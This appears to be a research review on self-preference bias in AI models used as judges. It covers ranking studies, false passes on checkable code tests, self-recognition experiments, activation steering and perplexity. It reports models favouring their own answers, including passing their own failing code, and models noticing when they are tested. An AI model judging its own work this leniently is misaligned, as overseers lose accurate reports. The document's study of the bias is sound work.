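Ansari and colleagues tested eight newer models on their medical questions, and all of them favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The study included a top model and a cheaper one from each of four developers. At three of the four, the top model was more biased: GPT-5.6 Sol more than Terra, Claude Opus 5 more than Sonnet 5, and Qwen 3.5 122B more than Qwen 3.8 27B. At Google, the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash was more biased (1.24 positions) than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.68). Ansari and colleagues conclude that bias does not follow the quality of a model's answers, though their figures show a slight tendency towards more bias in better models. The rank correlation between quality and bias is about 0.55 when each model's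 vote for itself is left out, but chance could easily produce that with only eight models.

In a second experiment, the same eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient, and then ranked the conversations, including their own, after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first after two turns and last after eight, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did, by 0.62 positions at two turns and 0.41 at eight. The estimates for the other models were also positive at every length, though the average was about half as large as for single answers. Sol's bias fell from 2.94 positions on single answers to an average of 0.89 in the consultations, so a model's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another.

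These results look very different from those of Yang and colleagues, in which nine models favoured others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score in that study, while its successor Sonnet 5 favoured itself by 0.65 positions here. The two studies also used different tasks and reference verdicts, so the difference may not come from the models.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses three leading models as judges, found no strong sign that judges gave their own model families lower failure rates. The comparison between models stayed stable whichever judge graded, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded alone. Gemini was also the least stable judge and agreed least with human raters, so its different results need not come from favouritism. The check would miss a small bias because it looked only for changes larger than the normal variation between repeated runs.

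The medical study dates from September 2026 and does not cover later models. Ansari and colleagues add results for new models to a public leaderboard.

### False passes on checkable criteria

Rankings and near-ties depend on taste, but Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, so judges can't legitimately disagree about them. Twelve models both wrote and judged responses on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with formal instructions, such as using no commas. The second benchmark consisted of 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests. For each test, the judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass, and running the test supplied the reference verdict.

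The measure counts false passes, which are failed criteria that the judge marks as met. It divides the judge's false-pass rate on its own work by its average rate on unrelated models' work:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.2 although 97% of its verdicts were correct, the highest accuracy of the twelve. These are the figures behind some of the ratios:

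| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1,629 of 2,095 (77.8%) | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 926 of 1,772 (52.3%) | 50.9% | 1.0 |
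| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's accuracy is so high because only 128 of its roughly 68,000 verdicts on twelve models' programs, or 0.2%, were false passes for its own programs. These errors make up only 2.3% of the 5,685 verdicts on its own programs, because its programs passed 94% of the tests and left few failures to miss. On a leaderboard, the errors would raise GPT-5's score by about 2 points. They matter much more if GPT-5 has to decide whether its own code is ready to use, because it would miss 38% of the failed tests.

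The ratio also depends heavily on how well the judge assesses other models' code. If GPT-5 had passed 10% of unrelated failures, its ratio would have been 3.8 with no change in how it treated its own code. When the denominator is close to zero, the ratio becomes almost meaningless. On the programs that the twelve judges found easiest to assess, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 92.5, with a confidence interval from 30 to 6,939.

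GPT-5 still stands out when the two false-pass rates are subtracted instead of divided. Its gap is 36 percentage points, the largest of the twelve, compared with 20 for Llama 4 Maverick and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A low ratio does not make a judge useful either. Gemma 3 27B treated all authors almost equally but passed half of the failures. Qwen 3 235B passed few failures from anyone, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct, so it must have rejected much working code.

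The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were significantly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 false passes out of 32 failures, and its confidence interval is 0.48 to 2.53.

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, has subjective criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference verdict. GPT-5 passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick, which had favoured itself on code, had a ratio of 0.71. After an adjustment for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more than the reference did on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more.

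These ratios may be too low for models that voted on the reference. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five voters, had a ratio of 1.00, which rose to 1.26 when Pombal and colleagues removed its family from the vote. The same change raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67.

Judges' leniency towards themselves also depended on the type of criterion. On emergency referrals, the odds of a false pass rose about 2.2 times as much for their own answers as for others'. The factor was 6.5 for communication, but its interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. It was only 1.08 for criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy.

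### Do harder mistakes explain GPT-5's ratio?

The guessing objection applies to these ratios too. GPT-5 writes good code, so the tests it fails are probably difficult, and its faulty programs may look more convincing than a weak model's. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that judges found better models' failures harder to assess.

The researchers first tried to control for difficulty by grouping programs according to how accurately the twelve judges had assessed them. Among programs assessed with 50–60% accuracy, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7. It was 14.7 in the next group and 7.4 in the one after, though the last estimate is very uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio varied from 1.1 in the 50–60% group to 7.4 in the 80–90% group, so difficulty may explain its result in one group but not in another.

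A stricter control used only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-OSS-120B's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. All three confidence intervals start at 3.1 or higher. Like the evaluator-quality baseline of Roytburg and colleagues, this control compares how the judge treats its own failure and another model's failure on the same item.

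This control rules out test difficulty as the explanation, but like that baseline, it can't guarantee that the two failures are equally easy to spot. GPT-5 may also be repeating its own misreading of a problem when it judges. Roytburg and colleagues checked for such shared mistakes, but neither of the controls on code does.

The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated them as if every test were independent, but one faulty program can fail many tests. Each problem has 32 tests on average, so GPT-5's 337 failures could come from as few as a dozen programs, and its 128 false passes from four or five. The evidence for some excess leniency in GPT-5 is good, but the figure of 20 could change a great deal with a different set of problems.

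### Why a better judge can have a higher ratio

All four judges that were right on more than 90% of the code tests had ratios of at least 1.7. The other eight had ratios from 0.8 to 2.2. A more accurate judge can have a high ratio and still pass less of its own faulty code than a weaker judge does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 30% of its own failures, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 78%. Better judges catch more errors of every kind, but the ratio rises if they improve faster on other models' errors than on their own.

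The same process may appear in a test of reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of IFEval criteria correctly and had a ratio of 0.98. At high effort, its accuracy rose to 92% and its ratio to 1.63. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed with more effort, and its ratio moved between 1.5 and 1.7 without a clear trend. The samples are small, but there is no sign that more reasoning makes a judge treat authors more equally.

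### Which format shows the least bias?

Pombal and colleagues also ran the IFEval test in different formats, using the nine open-weight judges. Pairwise comparison produced clearly more self-preference than rubrics or single scores, which produced similar amounts. Checking criteria one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking them all together.

They suggest that a direct comparison helps a judge identify and favour its own answer. A simpler explanation is that a slight preference is enough to decide a close contest but is less likely to change a judgment on a yes-or-no criterion. The errors in the rubric format fit this explanation. When Pombal and colleagues turned the rubric results into contests between models, at least 88% of each judge's errors in its own favour changed a deserved loss into a tie, and the rest changed it into a win.

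Adding criteria to a ranking does not have the same effect. The judges in the medical study scored each answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking all eight. When Ansari and colleagues removed these criteria for 100 questions, the average bias was 1.26 positions, compared with 1.22 in the main experiment. Even with the criteria, the judges compared their own answers directly with competitors' answers, and their rankings didn't have to follow their scores.

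### Developers' own tests

Anthropic has published several tests of self-preference in its Claude models, including one in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for that model. The model being tested sees several items, is told that it wrote one of them, and picks the best. The test measures how much more often the model picks an item when the prompt names the model as the author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias of the Claude models compared.

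Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) reproduced this ranking with four Claude models using Bloom, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated tests, in which one model invents the scenarios, plays the user and scores the replies. In one scenario, the tested model chooses between research abstracts of similar quality, one of which is supposedly its own. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of self-preference in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably with the reasoning effort of the model running the test.

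Claude Opus 4.1 ran and scored these tests, but it was also one of the four models tested. Its scores agreed well with human scores (a correlation of 0.86) on 40 transcripts covering various behaviours. When Gupta and colleagues ran Bloom on other behaviours, Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ.

More reasoning reduced self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4, apparently the opposite of what Pombal and colleagues found for Sonnet 4.5. The reduction came from Sonnet 4 more often pointing out the conflict of interest and declining to judge its own work, not from choosing more evenly among the options. Declining is reasonable in conversation, but it doesn't give a verdict to an automated system that requires one.

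In a later test, Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that Claude had written some. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this label raised the scores from Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between. This is the clearest case of stronger models judging more fairly, but it covers only one developer's models and measures how they respond when told who the author is.

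A model that does well on such a test may still judge unlabelled work unfairly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the system card's comparison and had the most negative bias score in Yang and colleagues' study. But when it judged code with no author named, it passed 30% of its own failures and 17% of unrelated models' failures.

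## Do models favour their own text because they recognise it?

If the prompt doesn't name the author, a judge must recognise its own text to favour it for being its own. Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models do recognise their own text and favour it for that reason, and their experiment remains the main evidence for the idea. It shows that recognition and preference are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Later tests suggest that many models simply label whichever text they rate higher as their own.

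### The 2024 experiment

Panickssery and colleagues used 2,000 news articles from two collections. XSUM pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by people, and CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with three or four highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B wrote summaries in the same formats. The researchers tidied the punctuation and capital letters so that these would not reveal the author.

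Each model then saw an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and had to pick either the one it had written or the one it preferred. The recognition and preference scores are the probabilities that the model gave to its own summary in each task, averaged over the two orders in which the summaries appeared. A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. The other two models were close to chance, with recognition scores between 0.48 and 0.54. On CNN, Llama 2 reversed nearly every recognition choice when the order of the summaries changed. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones.

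The models did worse when they saw one summary and had to say whether they had written it. GPT-4 almost always answered no. No matter who wrote the summary, GPT-4's average confidence that the text was its own stayed below 0.2, while GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's stayed above 0.7.

GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries, with scores of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN. To test whether its summaries were better, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 people, who made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries. These raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave itself. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because its overall scores seem to include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the raters did not judge and against which all the models favoured themselves most.

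Another sign of bias doesn't depend on human ratings. If GPT-4 gives itself a score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 should give itself 0.3 against GPT-4. The two models' scores added up to more than 1, so on some articles each must have preferred its own summary, and at least one of them was wrong.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles from one collection and keeping the rest for testing. GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.90. Its preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90, although the training data contained nothing about quality. On CNN, recognition rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and preference from 0.43 to 0.97. Training on 2 or 10 examples had smaller effects, and across all the trained versions preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

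Panickssery and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both passed 90% accuracy at recognising their own text after this training, but their tables don't support this for Llama 2. Its recognition score on the dataset it had trained on was only 0.45 for XSUM and 0.59 for CNN. Its individual choices on XSUM look better, with 65% right in both orders and 8% wrong in both. The evidence for a linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference therefore comes mainly from GPT-3.5.

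### Does recognition cause the preference?

When a model prefers a text and also identifies it as its own, recognition might cause the preference, the preference might cause the model to identify the text as its own, or some feature of the text, such as its length, might cause both. Panickssery and colleagues offer three arguments that recognition causes the preference.

They first consider whether training had improved the models' writing, so that the models recognised their summaries by their quality. When judges compared summaries from the trained and original models, their average preference for the trained models' work was 0.46, slightly below the neutral 0.5. Better writing therefore can't explain the link. But a model asked which summary it wrote may still just pick the one it likes more.

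Their next argument uses control tasks. They trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the one that was easier to read, and still others to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same straight line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that unrelated effects of training don't explain the link. Here are GPT-3.5's scores on CNN after different kinds of training on that collection:

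| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary (500 articles) | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| The more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Always "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

GPT-3.5's summaries were probably shorter than the others, so a copy that has learned to pick the longer summary will usually pick one that GPT-3.5 didn't write. The copy did this both when asked which summary it had written and when asked which it preferred. The scores therefore suggest that one learned rule may have produced both sets of answers, which differs from the researchers' conclusion.

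Training on recognition could have worked like training on length, with GPT-3.5 learning to give the number of the summary that had a certain style, whatever the question was. The prompts would have made this easy, because both questions came with the same system instructions and layout, and both required the answer "1" or "2". One test would be to ask the trained model an unrelated question, such as which summary mentions more place names. If it also picked its own summary then, it would be following a habit.

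One result in the paper's appendix counts against the habit explanation. GPT-3.5 rated summaries one at a time, from 1 to 5, so it had no pair to choose from. When its ratings were later paired, it had given its own XSUM summaries 53% of the combined rating against human ones before training. This share was 75% after recognition training on XSUM, compared with 62% after readability training and 52% after length training. Recognition training also raised its share against Claude 2, whose summaries had not appeared in the training, from 50% to 60%.

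So recognition training affected self-preference in a way that the control tasks did not. But the effect was weaker with CNN training data: GPT-3.5's self-preference share against human summaries was 66% after recognition training and 62% after readability training. Llama 2's ratings barely changed after any of the training.

The third argument comes from labels. Panickssery and colleagues added the name of the supposed author after each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped, and recorded how strongly each judge preferred the summary it had actually written:

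| Judge | XSUM, no names | XSUM, correct | XSUM, swapped | CNN, no names | CNN, correct | CNN, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 switched to the other summary when that summary was labelled as GPT-4's. On CNN, it still preferred its own summary when that was labelled with the other author's name, so its preference there must have come mostly from the text. Llama 2's preference for its own summaries rose sharply when the summaries were labelled with names, whether or not the names were correct, which is hard to explain by recognition or quality.

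The GPT-4 result on XSUM is good evidence that labelling a text with an author can change a model's verdict on it. It doesn't show that GPT-4 recognises the author when there is no label, which the hypothesis also requires.

### Re-running the experiment in 2026

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their evaluator-quality baseline, which compares a judge's votes for its own losing answers with its votes for other models' losing answers. GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts.

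GPT-4 chose its own summary over a better one 49% of the time on CNN and 47% on XSUM, but it chose other models' worse summaries more often, about 67% and 70% of the time. Its excess preference for its own summaries was therefore negative, at −17.8 percentage points on CNN and −22.8 on XSUM. For GPT-3.5, the figures were −22.2 and −19.8. If these judges recognised their own summaries and favoured them for that reason, the figures should have been positive.

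The negative figures don't mean that the judges were biased against themselves. The substitute summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in GPT-4's case, and GPT-4 may have been right to rate them above its own. The samples were also small, with 59 to 173 examples per result. The re-run covers only summaries that GPT-5 rated worse, so a judge could still favour itself when two summaries are equally good.

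### Picking the best text instead of their own

Recognition can explain self-preference only if models can recognise their own work. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested this with questions modelled on the security questions that banks ask their customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were meant to reveal whether another copy of the same model had replied. Many required a nearly random choice, such as inventing an entity and describing three of its powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

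Some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time on particular questions, but none did so consistently. The models also did no better on questions they had written. When choosing between two answers, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could tell them apart but usually identified Opus's answer as its own.

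Across the group, weaker models picked stronger models' answers as their own, while stronger models picked the answers they had written. The resulting order resembled a public ranking of the models' abilities, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Davidson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked the models which answer they preferred. They suggest that training, which rewards models for producing answers that people like, may lead a model to treat "the answer I would give" and "the best answer" as the same thing.

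The largest recent test, *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It covered 21 models and used summaries of how-to articles, chat replies, answers to safety questions, and code. A model's accuracy at picking out its own text from a pair rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which its rating exceeded the other model's on Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from different models. When the other model's rating was much higher, accuracy fell below 50%. Models that more often identified their own text in a pair also more often preferred it, and this relationship accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation, depending on the type of text.

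Quality doesn't seem to fully explain how well models recognise their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would tell its own text from that of an author with the same Arena rating, and the average was 60%. The estimate was clearly above chance in 17 of 23 set-ups (some models count twice, with and without extended reasoning). The researchers conclude that some models really can recognise their own text.

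However, self-preference could produce the same result without recognition. Two models with the same rating are equally popular with people, but a judge may still prefer its own style. If it says it wrote whichever text it prefers, it will pick its own more than half the time. The preference would then cause the apparent recognition, the opposite of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for the length or correctness of the texts, either of which could help a model pick out its own.

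### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the form of the question. These are St. Amand and colleagues' estimates of accuracy against equally rated authors, for a selection of models:

| Model | Picks from a pair | Judges one text | Picks from a pair in its own earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% |
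| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 53% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% | 51% |

In the last column, both texts appeared as the assistant's earlier replies in the conversation. This made recognition easier for the two Claude models and harder for Qwen and Llama.

Most models do better with a pair because they can compare the texts, but this explains only part of the gap. Davidson and colleagues use a simple model of recognition in which each text produces a noisy impression of being the model's own. The impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for other authors' texts and on *X* for the model's own, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the model picks the text with the stronger impression, its accuracy on pairs is

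$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a single text, the best rule is to say yes when the impression is above *X*/2, which gives an accuracy of Φ(*X*/2).

Qwen was right on 78% of pairs, which implies that *X* is about 1.1. At that value it should be right on about 71% of single texts, but it was right on only 51%. Its threshold may have been badly placed, for instance so that it almost always answered that a text was not its own. Or it may have done well on pairs by choosing the better text, which helps less when there is no second text to compare.

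Naming the author of a text is harder still. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Every model then chose the author of each text from a list of all ten. Accuracy was 10.3% on one set and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves.

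To do well on this test, a model must recognise both its own name and its own style. In its reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name on the grounds that the model had not been released. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude in half of the trials. It also attributed good writing to Claude and related models, so it may have claimed good texts as its own because it identified as Claude.

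Bai and colleagues also asked the models whether they had written each text. All ten models had F1 scores, which account for both missed texts and false claims, below 30%. Most were also less accurate than the 90% they would have got by always answering no, but low accuracy alone wouldn't show that they lacked recognition. A model that claimed all 100 of its own texts and 150 of the other 900 would be only 85% accurate, even though it could partly distinguish its own writing. Its F1 score would be 57%. Caution also played a part, since GPT-5's reasoning included the remark that claiming a text without certainty isn't a good idea.

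Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main reason for self-preference, and that familiar style is a more likely cause. Their results show that these models cannot reliably name themselves as the author. The results are weaker evidence about pairwise judging, where a model only has to detect that one of two texts is more like its own.

How well a model recognises its own text depends as much on who wrote the other text as on the question it is asked. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to pick out its own text from pairs drawn from four datasets. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the study of news summaries.) At first the model did well against people and, in most of the tests, against other models. But its texts were often longer than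 the others, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's but had little or no ability to tell it from other models'.

When shown one text at a time, Llama 3 8B assigned a higher probability of being its own work to its own text than to a human text in 57% to 66% of cases on three of the collections, and did no better than chance on the fourth. This measure is more lenient than counting yes and no answers, because a model that always answers "no" can still score well if it gives "yes" a higher probability for its own texts.

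Texts also differ in how many clues they contain about which model wrote them. Davidson and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus often began with a partial refusal and that Llama 3 70B often complimented the user. Among answers of up to 100 words, Opus identified its own 82% of the time when they had an opening remark of this kind and 62% of the time when they had neither a remark nor a refusal. The news summaries used by Panickssery and colleagues contain few such remarks, because the researchers asked for the summary alone and removed introductory phrases.

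A model that does well on one self-recognition task can fail on another. Panickssery and colleagues mention a 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and others in which GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4 at recognising its own ten-sentence fables. GPT-4 scored below 50%. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, tested whether six models could find the part of their own story that another model had changed. They did better than chance, but their success varied greatly with the pair of models.

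Many of these tests combine two abilities: telling two authors apart and identifying which one is oneself. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests them separately. It shows a model one text by a person and one by the model, labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2, and asks which entity is the model. It then presents two new texts and asks which entity wrote each. A model could match all the new texts correctly and still be wrong about which entity it is, much as GPT-3.5 was when it claimed Opus's answers as its own.

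### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ackerman and Panickssery collected cases in which Llama 3 8B had correctly claimed its own text and correctly denied writing a human's. They averaged the activations for each kind of text and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gave them a direction that they could strengthen or weaken in the model's activations.

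Adding this direction while the model was answering made it claim authorship, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship, no matter who had written the text. With the right strength and layer, both worked every time. Removing the direction entirely cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%. When the model read two texts, adding the direction to one of them could change which text it claimed to have written. Adding the direction did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, so the direction is not just a tendency to agree.

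However, the direction may represent something broader than "I wrote this". The texts that matched it most closely were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it least were unpleasant or technical. A model could use such a signal to separate chatbot writing from human writing, but it would be much less useful for telling one chatbot's writing from another's, which Llama 3 8B failed to do once the texts were the same length.

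Using the direction would test the 2024 hypothesis more directly than training does. A researcher could add it to one of two equally good summaries and ask the model which is better, without mentioning authorship. If the model preferred the altered summary, and adding other cheerful-sounding directions did not have the same effect, a belief about authorship would be a plausible cause.

Models can also react to their own text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain five models were about each next word while reading answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama 3.1 70B did not show the effect before it was trained as an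 assistant.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked models directly whether someone else had inserted text into their replies. The models could often tell, but they used a different internal mechanism from the one behind the change in certainty. A judge might therefore respond differently to its own writing and still fail to identify it when asked, so poor results on recognition tests don't prove that a judge is neutral. Part of the change in certainty comes from how predictable a model finds the words, and a model could prefer predictable words without any idea of who wrote them.

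Extra software can make self-recognition much more reliable. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses a separate classifier to detect, from a model's activations, whether that model wrote a text. The method identifies the source with over 98% accuracy when a hidden signal is added to the activations as the model writes. This is closer to watermarking than to a judge recognising its own style, and ordinary judges have no such signal.

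### Does teaching recognition make a judge biased?

St. Amand and colleagues extended the 2024 training experiment to a task that looks quite different from the training. They taught three small models to identify their own text, then had each rank its own answers among other models' answers to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval. A habit of answering "1" or "2" would be little help in ranking them.

After training on pairs of chat replies, two of the three models ranked their own answers higher than before: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B by 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Training on other kinds of text, or with the texts placed in earlier assistant turns, had weaker and less consistent effects. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked itself lower in five of seven training conditions, although it chose its own text more often when given a simple pair.

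The researchers then trained models to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B was trained to do this with Qwen's text, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. After Qwen was trained to do it with text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. St. Amand and colleagues interpret this as models preferring whichever text they identify as their own, because getting better at distinguishing styles would not by itself have shifted the preference to the other model's text.

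But the training also rewarded the models hundreds of times for choosing text with a particular style, and they may have kept choosing that style when asked for the best answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a model to pick the same texts as the work of "author B", without suggesting that author B is the model. If its rankings shifted just as much, recognising the texts as its own would not explain the shift.

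Either way, training of this kind can make a judge biased, and a developer could do it by accident. That doesn't show that recognition causes the bias in ordinary judges. If it did, models that recognise their own text better should generally be more biased, and one pair of models doesn't fit that pattern. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B are about equally good at telling their own text from an equally rated model's, with 65% and 64% accuracy. Yet on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, Roytburg and colleagues found a clear excess preference in Qwen and almost none in Llama. The recognition figures come from a different study with different tasks, and two models are too few to reject the hypothesis, but something besides the ability to recognise its own text must be contributing to Qwen's bias.

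## Can familiar wording or a claimed author explain the preference?

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each word of a text likely, given the words before it. For an answer of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, \text{prompt})\right)$$

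Suppose a model reads the answer "hot tea with milk" and gives the four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely words at each step. If the last word is "turmeric" instead, with a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to about 11.3.

A model writes by picking words it finds likely, so it usually assigns low perplexity to its own text. If judges reward low perplexity, they will tend to favour their own text whether or not they recognise it. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) suggested this explanation after finding that judges overrated likely texts and underrated unlikely ones in two tasks, turning data into sentences and correcting grammar. A few months later, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) reported the same "familiarity bias" in ratings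 of summaries in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*.

### Do judges reward predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the explanation on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had voted between two models' answers. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models, each of which had written some of those answers.

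Their measure of bias comes from research on fairness. A rule called equal opportunity requires a program that screens loan applications, for example, to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group. Applied to judges, the rule compares how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the other one:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

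When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.5%. The difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest of the eight. In one case, the voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer but GPT-4 preferred its own. The user had asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4's answer began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's went straight to the list.

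The bias looks much smaller if the same counts are used to compare overall win rates. GPT-4 gave itself 89.9% of the wins and people gave it 87.6%, a difference of 2.3 points. The fairness measure is more useful for checking whether a judge picks the other model's answer when people preferred it, but it can exaggerate the bias of a strong model. If 88% of voters preferred GPT-4's answer in each comparison, a judge that always sided with the majority would pick GPT-4 every time and score 1, the maximum, without any favouritism.

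Wataoka and colleagues tested the role of familiarity by grouping pairs of answers according to the difference in perplexity between the two. People may also prefer predictable text, perhaps because it is clearer, so the researchers compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Four of the six small judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. Random variation in single human votes may explain part of this gap, since it would weaken any pattern in people's choices.

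Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For pairs with the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges made similar choices in both sets, favoring another model's predictable answer about as much as their own. The researchers conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

This evidence excludes GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from it. They thought its preferences might come more from its habits as an assistant, such as stating its limits before answering.

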